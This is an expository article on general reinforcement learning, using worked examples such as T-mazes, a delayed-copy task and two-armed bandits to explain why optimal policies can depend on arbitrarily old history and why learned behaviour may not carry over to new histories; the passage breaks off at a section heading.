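# History-dependence of optimal policies in general reinforcement learning and the limits it puts on reusing learned behaviour

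## Histories, policies and environments

Reinforcement learning is the study of how an agent can learn to collect reward by trial and error. Most of its theory assumes that the agent meets the same situations again and again, so it can try different actions in each and keep whichever works best. General reinforcement learning drops this assumption. The environment can respond to everything that has happened since the start, and situations may never recur.

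In many ordinary settings, an agent never faces the same situation twice. Bowling and Elelimy (2025), in *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, point out that an agent cannot reset the real world or return to a state it has left. Even their own readers cannot return to the state they were in before they started reading. To work out what an agent can reuse from what it has learned in such settings, we first need exact definitions of the agent, its environment and what counts as doing well.

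### The interaction loop

Time runs in steps. At step $t$ the agent takes an action $a_t$ and then receives a percept $e_t = (o_t, r_t)$, which consists of an observation $o_t$ and a reward $r_t$ between 0 and 1. The history before step $t$ is the complete record so far:

$$h_{<t} = a_1 e_1 a_2 e_2 \dots a_{t-1} e_{t-1}.$$

Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a robot whose actions are motor commands and the data it sends over a network. Its observations come from cameras and other sensors, and its reward comes from a human supervisor or a module that checks whether it has reached a goal. The robot's history is everything it has sent and received, and in the general setting no shorter summary is guaranteed to hold all the relevant information.

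Two functions drive the loop. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability $\pi(a_t \mid h_{<t})$ of each action after each history. An environment $\nu$ gives the probability $\nu(e_t \mid h_{<t} a_t)$ of each percept after each history and action. (The letter $\mu$ stands for the true environment, which the agent usually does not know.) Together they fix the probability of any history, because one can multiply the steps:

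$$\nu^\pi(h_{1:t}) = \prod_{k=1}^{t} \pi(a_k \mid h_{<k})\, \nu(e_k \mid h_{<k} a_k).$$

This notation is close to that of Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*.

The history $h_{<k}$ appears in both factors, so the environment may respond differently to the same action depending on what came before. In *Position*, Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) mention a recommendation system that keeps suggesting one kind of content and changes what its user likes, so the same suggestion later gets a different response.

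A policy must specify what to do after every possible history, including those that never occur. With two actions and two percepts, there are $4^{20}$ histories of length twenty, about 1.1 trillion, and the agent will experience only one of them.

The remaining assumptions are that the sets of actions and percepts are finite, and that the agent is outside the environment and affects it only through its actions. Leike accepts that the second assumption holds for a chess program but is often false for a machine in the real world, because such a machine is part of the world it acts on.

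### Value, discounting and the effective horizon

The agent wants reward, but an endless stream of rewards can add up to infinity. The usual remedy is geometric discounting: choose a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 and count a reward $k$ steps ahead with weight $\gamma^k$. The return from step $t$ is then

$$R_t = (1-\gamma) \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_{t+k}.$$

The factor $(1-\gamma)$ is a convenience that keeps returns between 0 and 1, so an agent that receives reward 1 at every step has a return of exactly 1.

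The value $V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t})$ is the expected return after history $h_{<t}$ if the agent follows policy $\pi$ in environment $\nu$. The action-value $Q^\pi_\nu(h_{<t}, a_t)$ is the expected return if the agent first takes action $a_t$ and follows $\pi$ from then on. Each determines the other through the Bellman equations:

$$V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t}) = \sum_{a_t} \pi(a_t \mid h_{<t})\, Q^\pi_\nu(h_{<t}, a_t),$$

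$$Q^\pi_\nu(h_{<t}, a_t) = \sum_{e_t} \nu(e_t \mid h_{<t} a_t)\left[(1-\gamma)\, r_t + \gamma V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t} a_t e_t)\right].$$

The value of an action is $1 - \gamma$ times the immediate reward plus $\gamma$ times the expected value of the history that follows. Suppose $\gamma = 0.9$ and one action gives no immediate reward but leads, with equal probability, to a history of value 0.8 or one of value 0.4. Its action-value is $0.9 \times 0.6 = 0.54$. Another action gives the full reward of 1 immediately and always leads to a history of value 0.4. Its action-value is $0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.4 = 0.46$, so the first action is better even though it gives no immediate reward.

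The optimal value $V^*_\nu(h_{<t})$ is the highest value that any policy achieves after $h_{<t}$, and $Q^*_\nu$ is the matching action-value. An optimal policy $\pi^*_\nu$ attains $V^*_\nu$ after every history, so it always picks an action with the largest $Q^*_\nu$. Leike notes that such a policy always exists, and that at least one is deterministic, if the sets of actions and percepts are finite, rewards are bounded and the discount weights have a finite sum.

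The definition covers every history, including those that would never occur under the optimal policy. If an earlier mistake has left the agent in a bad position, the optimal policy still specifies the best way to continue. Optimality is also relative to an environment. Someone who knew $\mu$ could in principle compute $\pi^*_\mu$ without learning anything, but an agent that does not know $\mu$ has to learn what it can while it acts.

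Discounting also limits how far ahead the agent has to look. The weight that falls on rewards $H$ or more steps away is $(1-\gamma)\sum_{k=H}^{\infty}\gamma^k = \gamma^H$. For a tolerance $\eta$, the effective horizon $H(\eta)$ is the smallest $H$ for which this weight is at most $\eta$. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\eta = 0.001$ we need $0.9^H \le 0.001$, which gives

$$H \ge \frac{\ln 0.001}{\ln 0.9} \approx 65.6,$$

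so the effective horizon is 66 steps. Whatever happens after that can change the value by no more than a thousandth.

Some papers, including *Simple Agent, Complex Environment* (2021), use "effective horizon" for a different quantity, $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 here. The first ten steps carry only about 65% of the total weight, so the two quantities are not interchangeable.

Geometric discounting is also convenient because the horizon is the same at every time. If the weight of the reward at step $t$ instead falls like $t^{-\beta}$ for some $\beta > 1$, the effective horizon grows in proportion to $t$, so an older agent has to plan further ahead than a younger one. In either case, the horizon does not determine how much of the past the agent needs to remember, because it only concerns future rewards.

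### When the current state is enough

A Markov decision process, or MDP, is an environment in which the last observation and the current action fix the probabilities of the next percept:

$$\nu(e_t \mid h_{<t} a_t) = \nu(e_t \mid o_{t-1} a_t).$$

In an MDP, the observation is called a state and written $s$. The optimal policy can ignore everything in the history except the current state. In general reinforcement learning, the optimal policy may also depend on earlier observations and actions.

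Suppose two histories $h$ and $h'$ end in the same state $s$, even if they differ in every other way. If the agent takes the same action after both, the next percept has the same distribution, by definition. If the same percept then follows both, the extended histories also end in the same state, so the argument repeats at every later step. Any plan for the future (any rule that chooses later actions from later percepts) therefore produces the same distribution over future percepts after $h$ as after $h'$.

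Value depends only on future rewards, and geometric discounting weights them by their distance from the present, regardless of the current time step. So the plan also has the same expected return after $h$ as after $h'$. The agent can choose from the same plans in both cases, since a policy can do after one history what it would do after the other. The best plan therefore has the same value after each, so $V^*_\nu(h) = V^*_\nu(h')$, and $Q^*_\nu(h, a) = Q^*_\nu(h', a)$ for every action $a$. An action that is best after $h$ is also best after $h'$, so the agent loses nothing by storing only one action per state. We can then write $Q^*(s,a)$ in place of $Q^*_\nu(h,a)$.

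The discounting matters here. If rewards instead stopped after step 100, the best choice in the same state could be to wait for a larger reward at step 10 but to take whatever is available at step 99, so the agent would need to know the time step as well as the state. The rules of the environment must also be stationary, meaning that they do not change over time. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) accordingly takes a policy that uses only the current state as its default when transitions and rewards are Markovian and stationary.

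Whether an environment is an MDP can depend on what we count as one observation. According to Leike, most Atari 2600 games become MDPs if each percept contains the last four frames of video. A single frame would not be enough in a game like *Pong* because it shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving.

In a partially observable MDP, or POMDP, the underlying state follows the Markov rule, but the agent sees only percepts whose probabilities depend on that state.

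If we allow infinitely many states, every environment is a POMDP, because we can take the histories as the states. This is sometimes useful for proofs, but it loses the benefit of having states, which is that different histories can share one.

### Learning by returning to the same state

So far the environment has been known. What does an agent do in an MDP whose probabilities it does not know? One standard answer is Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989. The agent keeps a table with one entry $Q(s,a)$ for each state and action. Whenever it takes action $a$ in state $s$, receives reward $r$ and arrives in state $s'$, it adjusts that one entry:

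$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[(1-\gamma)\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a') - Q(s,a)\right].$$

Together, the first two terms in the bracket are a new estimate of the action's value, based on what just happened. The step size $\alpha$ controls how far the old entry moves towards this estimate. The agent never learns the environment's probabilities. It only needs the table, where it can look up the action with the largest entry.

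All of this relies on the agent returning to the same entry many times. If $\alpha = 0.1$ and the fresh estimate is the same correct value every time, each visit removes a tenth of the remaining error in the entry, and the agent needs 44 visits to reduce the error to a hundredth of its original size. Real estimates are noisier because rewards and transitions are random, and only repeated visits average out the noise.

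Delayed rewards increase the number of visits an agent must make. In a corridor of ten states with a single reward on leaving the last one, an agent whose table starts at zero changes only the tenth state's entry on its first trip. The second trip also changes the ninth state's entry, and the first state's entry stays at zero until the tenth trip. If a state offers several actions, the agent must also return to it to try the others.

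The standard proof that Q-learning finds the optimal values in a finite MDP requires the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often, with step sizes that shrink at a suitable rate. If the algorithm uses the whole history in place of the state, each table entry receives at most one update, because each history is longer than the last. The agent therefore never reuses a value it has learned.

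Even ordinary MDPs can have a mild form of this problem. Leike puts the number of states in an Atari game at up to $256^{128}$, most of them unreachable, and no agent will visit more than a tiny fraction. In such cases practitioners replace the table with a fitted function, often a neural network, so that an update for one state also changes the estimates for similar states. This helps only if states whose estimates change together require similar behaviour.

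The optimal policy in an MDP can depend on the current state alone, but an agent that is still learning chooses actions using a table built from its past experience. Two Q-learners with different experiences may therefore act differently in the same state. So an environment that contains another learner is generally not an MDP from the agent's point of view, even when the rest of the environment is Markov.

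### Where the general framework came from

Marcus Hutter set out the framework in 2000, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. He wanted a formal account of an agent that faces an unknown environment with an unknown goal. To keep the account general, he assumed only that the environment was computable. The result was AIXI, an idealised agent that plans with a weighted average of all computable environments. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) contrasts his theory with the algorithms of the time, which he says worked only in restricted domains, such as Markovian ones. In his theory, actions and percepts may depend on arbitrary past events, and "the state space is the space of complete histories".

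*From AGI to ASI* (2026) still uses "general" in that sense, explaining that the dynamics and rewards can be arbitrary computable functions. Computability is separate from dependence on history, though, and much of the theory needs only a countable class of candidate environments, whether or not they are computable.

Others then investigated what agents can achieve in this setting. Shane Legg's thesis, *Machine super intelligence* (2008), studied optimal behaviour in unknown computable environments. In *Theory of general reinforcement learning*, Lattimore looked for the largest class of environments in which learning is possible. To make the problem tractable, he ignored computing requirements and considered only how much experience an agent needs. He found that in some extreme cases no amount is enough.

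Leike drops the usual assumptions that the agent can see everything relevant, that the number of states is finite, and that the agent can recover from its mistakes. He gives everyday reasons. Someone at the supermarket has to remember what is missing at home, because nothing in the shop will show it, and a robot that drives off a cliff cannot start again the way an Atari player can after losing a game. Majeed (2021), in *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning*, makes much the same case from human life: people cannot revisit their past, and their latest observations do not tell them all they need, yet they cope with a great variety of tasks.

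More recently, researchers on continual learning (agents that never stop learning) have arrived at nearly the same formalism. Bowling and Elelimy, and also Behdin and colleagues, define an environment as a function from histories and actions to distributions over observations. They disagree with earlier work on general reinforcement learning about the goal. Bowling and Elelimy argue that agents should not aim for an optimal policy, since an agent that found one could stop learning. They would rather judge an agent by how well it did in the situations it encountered. Theorists of general reinforcement learning still mostly judge agents against the optimal policy, even where no agent can reach it.

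## Why the best action can depend on events far in the past

In an MDP, the agent can choose its best action from the current state alone. In other environments, it may need to know what happened at the first step. One old observation may determine a much later choice, or the number of old observations that still matter may keep growing. The agent may also need its history because it does not yet know which environment it is in. Examples small enough to work out by hand show that these cases place very different demands on memory.

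### One old fact

Suppose an agent sees a sign at step 1 that reads "left" or "right" with equal probability. It then walks down a corridor for $n$ steps, all of which look the same, and reaches two doors. The door that matches the sign gives a reward of 1 and the other gives nothing.

The optimal policy picks the door named on the sign, so it uses an observation from more than $n$ steps ago. Now take a policy that sees only the last $k$ steps. If $k \le n$, the sign is out of view and everything the policy can see is the same in both cases. It must therefore choose the left door with the same probability $p$ whatever the sign said, and its expected reward is

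$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,p + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1-p) = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

This is no better than guessing, but a policy that stores one bit when it reads the sign gets the full reward of 1, however long the corridor is.

A policy can depend on events far in the past without needing a large memory. *The Complexity of POMDPs with Long-run Average Objectives* (Chatterjee, Saona and Ziliotto, 2019) distinguishes finite recall from finite memory. A policy has finite recall if it uses only the last $k$ steps for some fixed $k$. It has finite memory if it keeps one of a finite number of internal states and updates that state at each step. Every finite-recall policy has finite memory, but the reverse is not true, because a policy that stores one bit can handle corridors of every length, while any fixed window is too short for some of them.

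With $R$ doors and $R$ possible signs, the agent needs $\log_2 R$ bits of memory, however long the corridor is. *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation under Partial Observability* (2026) tests this with networks that learn to imitate an expert in such a corridor. Every network that learned the task carried at least $\log_2 R$ bits along the whole corridor and none after the junction.

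The agent in our corridor can only walk forward, because the example fails if it has free choices there. If it had two equally good lanes, it could take the left lane after a "left" sign and stay in it, and a policy that saw only the last step could then infer the sign from its own previous action. In *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?*, Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2023) analyse the benchmark task Repeat First, in which the reward depends on the first observation throughout an episode of up to 831 steps. They find that an optimal policy only has to look back two steps, because its own actions can carry that observation forward.

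This kind of environment is called a T-maze, and researchers have used it to test memory since Bram Bakker brought it into reinforcement learning in 2001. In the version that Ni and colleagues use, the best policy earns 1.0 and the best policy without memory earns 0.5, as in our calculation. Their transformers, which had the whole episode as input, solved mazes that required remembering the sign for 1,500 steps. Their LSTMs, which compress the past into a fixed-size state, began to fail at 250 steps. An LSTM can easily hold the one bit that the optimal policy needs, so the difficulty must have been in learning to store it.

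A more basic failure occurs when the window is too short to include the event that matters. *Decision Titan* (2026) compares two models with five-step windows in a maze where the agent has to remember something for six steps. The ordinary model failed, while a version with an added long-term memory solved the maze. The two algorithms in *Tractable Offline Learning of Regular Decision Processes* (2024) instead learn a small automaton, a machine with a finite number of internal states. They found the optimal policy for a T-maze, where the automaton can stay in the same state for the whole length of the corridor.

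### Facts that pile up

An agent may need only one bit of memory, even for an endless series of signs. *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an Endless T-Maze, in which the agent passes through one corridor after another. Each corridor has its own sign, which is useless once the next corridor begins, so the agent can overwrite the old bit. The agent's memory has to grow only if relevant facts arrive faster than it can discard them.

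In one environment where the best action depends on events far in the past, the agent sees a random bit at every step, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. At every even step $t$, it earns 1 if its action equals the bit it saw at step $t/2$, and otherwise it earns nothing. It also earns nothing at odd steps. To earn the reward at step 10, for example, it has to give the bit from step 5, and at step 1,000 it has to give the bit from step 500.

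An agent that remembers everything answers every question correctly, so it earns 1 per question. It can discard each bit after answering the question about it, but two new bits arrive for every question. Just before it acts at step $t$, it still has to answer questions about the bits from steps $t/2$ to $t-1$. It therefore has to store $t/2$ bits, which is 500 bits at step 1,000 and 500,000 at step 1,000,000.

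A policy with a fixed memory of $B$ bits can do a little better by compressing the waiting bits than by storing $B$ of them and guessing the rest. Suppose it has one bit of memory and three random bits to remember. If it stores one of them and guesses the other two, its average accuracy is 2/3. If it stores whichever value occurs at least twice and gives that value as the answer to all three questions, each answer is right with probability 3/4. The bound in *Random Access Codes* (2026) implies that no method does better on average.

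Compression cannot keep up with a growing backlog, though. Suppose a policy stores $m$ random bits in $B$ bits of memory, and can recover each of them with probability at least $p$. *Dense Quantum Coding and a Lower Bound for 1-way Quantum Automata* contains a proof that

$$B \ge (1 - S(p))\,m, \qquad S(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

The entropy $S(p)$ measures the uncertainty that remains about each bit. It is 0 when $p = 1$, so perfect recall takes one bit of memory per bit stored, and 1 when $p = 1/2$, so guessing takes no memory.

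In our environment $m = t/2$, which gives $1 - S(p) \le 2B/t$. If $B$ is fixed, the right-hand side shrinks to zero as $t$ grows, so $p$ has to fall towards 1/2. The same inequality holds if $p$ is the average accuracy over the waiting questions, because $S$ is concave. Near $p = 1/2$ we can turn it into an explicit limit:

$$p \le \frac{1}{2} + \sqrt{\frac{B \ln 2}{t}}.$$

With ten bits of memory, average accuracy on the questions pending at step 2,000 is at most 55.9%, and at step 200,000 it is at most 50.6%. With a million bits, the decline comes later, but the limit still falls to 50.8% by step ten billion.

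The argument holds even though each reward reveals the bit that the agent has just tried to recall, and the agent might use that bit to work out later answers. The bound in *Optimal lower bounds for quantum automata and random access codes* applies even if the agent already knows every later bit in the stored string when it recovers one. If we write the waiting bits in reverse order, those later bits are exactly the ones that the rewards have revealed. New bits that arrive in the meantime are independent of the old ones, so they do not help either.

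The bound applies to average accuracy, not to each question. An agent with one bit of memory and a clock could store the step-1 bit until step 2, the step-2 bit until step 4, the step-4 bit until step 8, and so on. It would answer the questions at steps 2, 4, 8 and so on with certainty, but by step 1,024 those are only 10 of 512 questions, and its overall accuracy is about 51%.

This example needs an environment whose memory grows, because the environment must keep the old bits to check the answers. Chatterjee and colleagues prove that in a POMDP with finitely many hidden states, for any tolerance, some finite-memory policy achieves a long-run average reward within that tolerance of the best possible. In our environment the best average is 1/2 per step, but the average of every finite-memory policy falls to 1/4, so no POMDP with finitely many hidden states can describe it.

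### Not knowing which environment it is

So far the agent has known the rules, and old events mattered because the rules depended on them. If the agent does not know which rules apply, old events can matter even when the rules do not depend on the past.

Suppose an agent can pull one of two arms at each step, and each pull pays either 1 or 0. Either arm 1 pays with probability 0.8 and arm 2 with probability 0.2, or the reverse. If the agent knew which arm was better, it would pull that arm every time and would need no memory. But suppose it starts out thinking that the two possibilities are equally likely. By Bayes' rule, each outcome multiplies the odds that arm 1 is better by the ratio of two probabilities:

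| Outcome | Probability if arm 1 is better | Probability if arm 2 is better | Odds change by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm 1 pays | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 |
| Arm 1 does not pay | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1/4 |
| Arm 2 pays | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1/4 |
| Arm 2 does not pay | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 |

Let $s_1$ and $f_1$ be the numbers of successes and failures on arm 1, and $s_2$ and $f_2$ those on arm 2. The odds start at 1, so after any history they are

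$$\frac{P(\text{arm 1 is better} \mid h)}{P(\text{arm 2 is better} \mid h)} = 4^{D}, \qquad D = (s_1 - f_1) - (s_2 - f_2).$$

Every outcome the agent has seen adds $+1$ or $-1$ to $D$, and the oldest counts as much as the newest. If $D = 1$, the probability that arm 1 is better is 0.8, so arm 1 gives a reward with probability $0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.68$, and arm 2 with probability 0.32.

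The Bayes-optimal policy, which maximises expected return given the agent's beliefs, pulls arm 1 if $D$ is positive and arm 2 if $D$ is negative. Whichever arm the agent pulls, $D$ rises with probability 0.8 if arm 1 is better and with probability 0.2 if arm 2 is better. Testing the arm that looks worse therefore gives no extra information, so the agent may as well pull the arm with the higher expected immediate reward.

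This has been known since 1956 for any two success rates that add up to 1, according to *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (2019). It does not hold for bandit problems in general, and *A Confirmation of a Conjecture on the Feldman's Two-armed Bandit Problem* (2022) cites counterexamples. The agent still needs its past outcomes to form its beliefs in those cases, but the rule for using them is more complicated.

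How can an early outcome tip a late choice? Suppose the agent starts with arm 1 and stays with its current arm whenever $D = 0$. Consider two histories of 21 steps:

- Arm 1 pays on the first 11 pulls and then fails 10 times. This gives $D = 1$, so the agent should stay with arm 1.
- Everything is the same except that the second pull fails. Now $D = -1$, so the agent should switch to arm 2.

The best next action differs between these histories, even though their last 19 steps are identical, including the agent's actions, and the optimal policy could produce either one. With 1,001 early pulls and 1,000 failures, the outcome of the second pull would decide the choice at step 2,002. Such long runs are very unlikely, but an optimal policy has to specify what to do after them.

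We can also describe the agent's situation as a single environment, the average of the two candidates weighted by the agent's beliefs. *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* (Hutter, 2002) defines this mixture for any countable class of candidates. In the mixture, arm 1 gives a reward with probability $0.2 + 0.6 \times 4^D/(1+4^D)$, which depends on the whole history even though neither candidate's reward probabilities do.

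The agent only needs to store the running total $D$, not each outcome. Kutay, Eryilmaz and Shroff (2026), in *Finite-Memory Control of POMDPs*, show how much better a running total can be than a window of the same size. In their example, an agent has to guess a hidden label from noisy readings, each of which is more likely to be right than wrong. The label never goes more than seven readings without changing, and the agent can see how many readings have come in since the last change. With three bits of memory, it can store the number of 1s since the last change, from 0 to 7, which is enough to guess optimally.

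If the agent uses those three bits to store the last three readings instead, it cannot always guess optimally. The sequences 0000001 and 1110001 have the same last four readings, so an agent that sees the current reading and remembers the three before it cannot tell them apart. But the first sequence contains one 1 and the second contains four, so the best guesses are 0 and 1 respectively. If each reading is right with probability 0.8, every reading multiplies the odds by 4 or 1/4, just as each pull does in the two-arm problem.

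This kind of history-dependence also affects agents that have finished training. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, had an agent guess the label of a picture of clothing until it guessed correctly, with a penalty for each wrong guess. The picture determines the label, so an agent that knew all the labels would need no memory. But on new pictures the agent may be wrong, and then it should try a different label. Their standard deep Q-learning agent kept giving the same wrong answer. An agent that worked by elimination did just as well in training and better on new pictures.

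Suppose an agent guesses between two equally likely labels until it finds the correct one. If it remembers a wrong first guess and switches, it makes half a wrong guess on average. An agent without memory that always gives the same answer has a 50% chance of being wrong forever. It would do better to choose at random at each step, which leads to one wrong guess on average. This example illustrates a general result in *Learning Algorithms for Intelligent Agents and Mechanisms* (2022) that the Bayes-optimal policy usually needs memory, and the best policy without memory is usually random.

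*Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (2012) restores the Markov property for an unknown MDP by adding the history to the state, but a state that contains the full history never recurs.

### Looking ahead and looking back

An old event can determine which action earns a reward now, even when the agent discounts future rewards. Discounting only limits how far ahead the agent has to look. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a tolerance of a thousandth, that limit, called the effective horizon, is 66 steps.

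In a corridor of 100 steps, the doors are 101 steps away at step 1, and a reward there adds only about 2.4 millionths to the value. When the agent reaches the doors, the same reward adds 0.1, because discounting always starts from the current step. Assuming no further rewards, the correct door has an action-value of 0.1 and the wrong one 0. The choice depends entirely on the sign, which is now 101 steps in the past, well beyond the effective horizon.

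This would change if we judged a policy only by its value at the start. A lemma from Leike implies that two policies that agree for the first $H$ steps have starting values within $\gamma^H$ of each other. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a policy could store the first 66 steps, act optimally during them and do anything afterwards, and it would lose no more than 0.001 in starting value. In the delayed-copy environment, where the agent must recall the bit from step $t/2$, this takes only 33 bits and a step counter. But the same policy could be guessing at every later step. An optimal policy must attain the highest value after every history, so its late mistakes would count as much as its early ones.

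Ni and colleagues define memory and credit assignment separately. Policy memory length is the number of recent steps that the policy uses. Credit assignment length is the number of future steps before the best action starts to earn more reward than the alternatives. In their T-maze, the agent has to look back over the whole episode but ahead only one step. In Umbrella Length, another benchmark task, the policy needs only the current observation, but a good action may not increase the reward until the end of the episode.

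Another version of the maze required the agent both to remember the sign and to learn to seek it out. The sign was one step to the left of the starting point, so the agent had to go there to read it before setting off down the corridor. The transformers had managed 1,500 steps in the original maze but failed at 250 in this one. They could remember a sign for that long, but they did not learn that reading it was worth a detour.

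### How strong the claim is

In some environments, optimal behaviour depends on arbitrarily long histories. This means that for every number $k$, there are two possible histories of the same length whose last $k$ steps are identical, but no action is optimal after both. No finite-recall policy can be optimal in these environments.

The condition requires a single environment in which every fixed window of recent steps is too short. A corridor of fixed length $n$ does not satisfy it, because a policy that sees the last $n+1$ steps is optimal at the doors. A longer corridor would make that window too short, but it would be a different environment. A corridor of random length does satisfy the condition, for example if there is a 1% chance at each step that the doors come next. So does the delayed-copy environment, because for any window of $k$ steps and any even $t$ greater than $2k$, changing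 the bit from step $t/2$ changes the best action at step $t$ but nothing in the window. The mixture in the two-arm problem also satisfies it.

The best action can depend on the distant past even in a small environment. Chatterjee and colleagues construct a POMDP with five hidden states in which the first signal reveals which of two subsystems the agent has entered. The subsystems require different actions, but the same sequence of later actions and signals can occur in both for any length of time. The best long-run average reward is 5/6, and no finite-recall policy gets more than 1/2.

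The claim also doesn't apply to every environment. In an MDP, some optimal policy needs only the most recent step. More generally, Ni and colleagues prove that if the expected reward and the next observation depend only on the last $m$ steps, some optimal policy needs only those $m$ steps. In other environments, events matter less as they get older, so an agent can ignore old ones and lose little reward.

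The two-arm problem shows how small that loss can be. An exactly optimal agent must track $D$ however large it gets. Suppose instead that the agent has only four bits, so it stores $D$ only between $-5$ and $5$ and leaves it unchanged when an outcome would push it past either limit. If arm 1 is better, $D$ rises with probability 0.8 at each step, and in the long run each value is four times as common as the one below it. The agent therefore spends nearly all its time near the upper limit and pulls the worse arm on no more than about one step in a thousand.

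## Why behaviour learned after one history may not help after the next

An agent with unlimited memory can store everything that has happened to it, but it still has to work out what to do next. In an unknown environment, its only evidence is its history so far, and it will never have exactly that history again.

### A tree of histories

The possible histories form a tree. The root is the empty history, and each step adds the agent's action and the percept that follows. With two actions and two percepts, every node has four branches, so there are $4^{10} = 1{,}048{,}576$ histories of ten steps. An agent that takes ten steps follows one path through this tree and can't return to an earlier node, because each step makes the history longer.

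The number of policies grows much faster. A deterministic policy fixes the agent's actions, so only the percepts can vary. It specifies one action at step 1, one at step 2 for each of the two possible percepts, one at step 3 for each of the four possible pairs of percepts, and so on. Over five steps that makes $1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31$ choices between two actions, so there are $2^{31}$ policies.

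| Steps | Histories of that length | Deterministic policies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 16 | 8 |
| 3 | 64 | 128 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 2,147,483,648 |
| 10 | 1,048,576 | about $9 \times 10^{307}$ |

A run of five steps involves only five of the 31 choices. Each of the other 26 could be either of two actions, so $2^{26}$ policies, about 67 million, would have acted the same way given the same percepts. The run gives no direct evidence about which of them is best.

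Q-learning, which corrects one entry in its table of action-values per step, learns nothing useful on this tree if we use histories in place of states. After history $h$, action $a$ and percept $e$, the agent corrects its entry for $h$ and $a$ using the entries for the new history $hae$, which still have their starting values. The agent never returns to $h$, so it never uses the corrected entry. At every step it chooses between entries that still have their starting values, so it behaves as it would have without any updates.

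Suppose every entry starts at zero and the agent breaks ties in favour of action 1. It will take action 1 forever, even if action 1 never gives a reward and action 2 always does. Exploring at random will occasionally earn it the reward from action 2, but won't make it choose action 2 more often. Collecting several rewards before each update doesn't help either, since the agent would still be correcting entries for histories it has already passed.

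The Bellman equations have a related problem. Take an MDP with one state and one action that always pays 0.7. With $\gamma = 0.9$, its value satisfies $V = 0.07 + 0.9V$, so $V = 0.7$. If we treat each history as separate, we get a chain of equations instead:

$$V(h_1) = 0.07 + 0.9\,V(h_2), \qquad V(h_2) = 0.07 + 0.9\,V(h_3), \qquad \dots$$

There is always one more unknown than there are Bellman equations, however many we write down. Hutter (2014), in *Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs*, points out that the right-hand side of each equation always refers to a longer history than the left, which rules out any learning method based on how often the agent visits each history.

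The chain still determines the values if we know the environment, because each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. But to use it, an agent would need to know the rewards after histories it has not reached.

### Two environments with the same past

Even a learning method less crude than a table cannot avoid the problem completely. We can see why by comparing two environments, $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$, which both have actions A and B. For the first 1,000 steps, A gives a reward of 1 and B gives 0 in both environments. From step 1,001 onwards, A still gives a reward in $\mu_A$, but only B does in $\mu_B$.

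Let $h$ be a history of 1,000 steps. The two environments give the same probability to each percept in $h$, so every policy $\pi$ produces $h$ with the same probability in both. The agent's choice at step 1,001 can depend only on $h$, so it also chooses A with the same probability $p$ in both. Its expected reward at that step is therefore $p$ in $\mu_A$ and $1-p$ in $\mu_B$. These add up to 1, so at least one of them is no more than 1/2.

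A Bayesian agent is in the same position. Its odds after $h$ are

$$\frac{P(\mu_A \mid h)}{P(\mu_B \mid h)} = \frac{P(\mu_A)}{P(\mu_B)} \cdot \frac{\mu_A^\pi(h)}{\mu_B^\pi(h)} = \frac{P(\mu_A)}{P(\mu_B)},$$

exactly what they were before it started. A thousand successes with A have not made $\mu_A$ any more likely relative to $\mu_B$.

The successes are good evidence against some other environments. If rewards were fair coin tosses, for example, the chance of 1,000 successes in a row would be $2^{-1000}$. But evidence can't distinguish between two environments that give it the same probability. Most people would bet on A at step 1,001, perhaps because a rule that never changes is simpler. That may be sensible, but the preference for simple rules comes from the agent's prior, not from the 1,000 steps. This is a version of the problem of induction.

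The argument shows only that the record up to $h$ is not enough to determine whether A is the right choice. What worked up to $h$ may well go on working.

The change could depend on the agent's actions instead of happening at a fixed time. We could define $\mu_B$ so that B becomes the rewarded action once the agent has chosen A 1,000 times. The agent would then cause the change by repeatedly choosing the rewarded action, and it could not tell the two environments apart until then.

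In these examples, the agent recovers quickly from a wrong guess because the reward at step 1,001 shows which environment it is in. It loses one reward, worth 0.1 in value if $\gamma = 0.9$. It would lose far more if the wrong action were a trap that ruled out all later reward.

### A hidden string of bits

We can make the loss permanent without traps by giving the agent a new choice of this kind at every step. Suppose we generate an infinite string of bits $b_1 b_2 b_3 \dots$ by tossing a fair coin for each bit before the agent starts. At step $t$ the agent chooses 0 or 1 and earns 1 if its action equals $b_t$ and 0 otherwise.

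Each string defines a different environment with a simple optimal policy, which is to choose $b_t$ at step $t$. This policy earns 1 at every step, so its value is 1. The agent must keep track of the current step but doesn't need to remember past percepts.

A learner doesn't know the string, but it finds out each bit just after it acts, because a reward of 1 means its action matched the bit and a reward of 0 means the bit was the other one. After a million steps it knows a million bits, but the next bit is independent of all of them, so the learner's expected reward is 1/2 whatever it does. By the law of large numbers, its average reward also tends to 1/2 with probability 1.

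In the delayed-copy environment, where the agent had to repeat the bit it saw at step $t/2$, an agent that remembered everything answered every question correctly. In the present case, an agent with perfect memory does no better than an agent with no memory.

We can also show this by counting. Over ten steps there are 1,024 possible strings and 1,024 possible sequences of rewards. From a deterministic policy's rewards, we can work out which actions it took and then which bits it was trying to match, so different strings must produce different sequences of rewards. Each sequence therefore occurs for exactly one string. Every deterministic policy earns all ten rewards on one string, none on another and five on 252, with an average of five across all strings. A sophisticated learning algorithm does no better on average than always choosing 0, so any gains on some strings are offset by losses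 on others.

### What stays optimal

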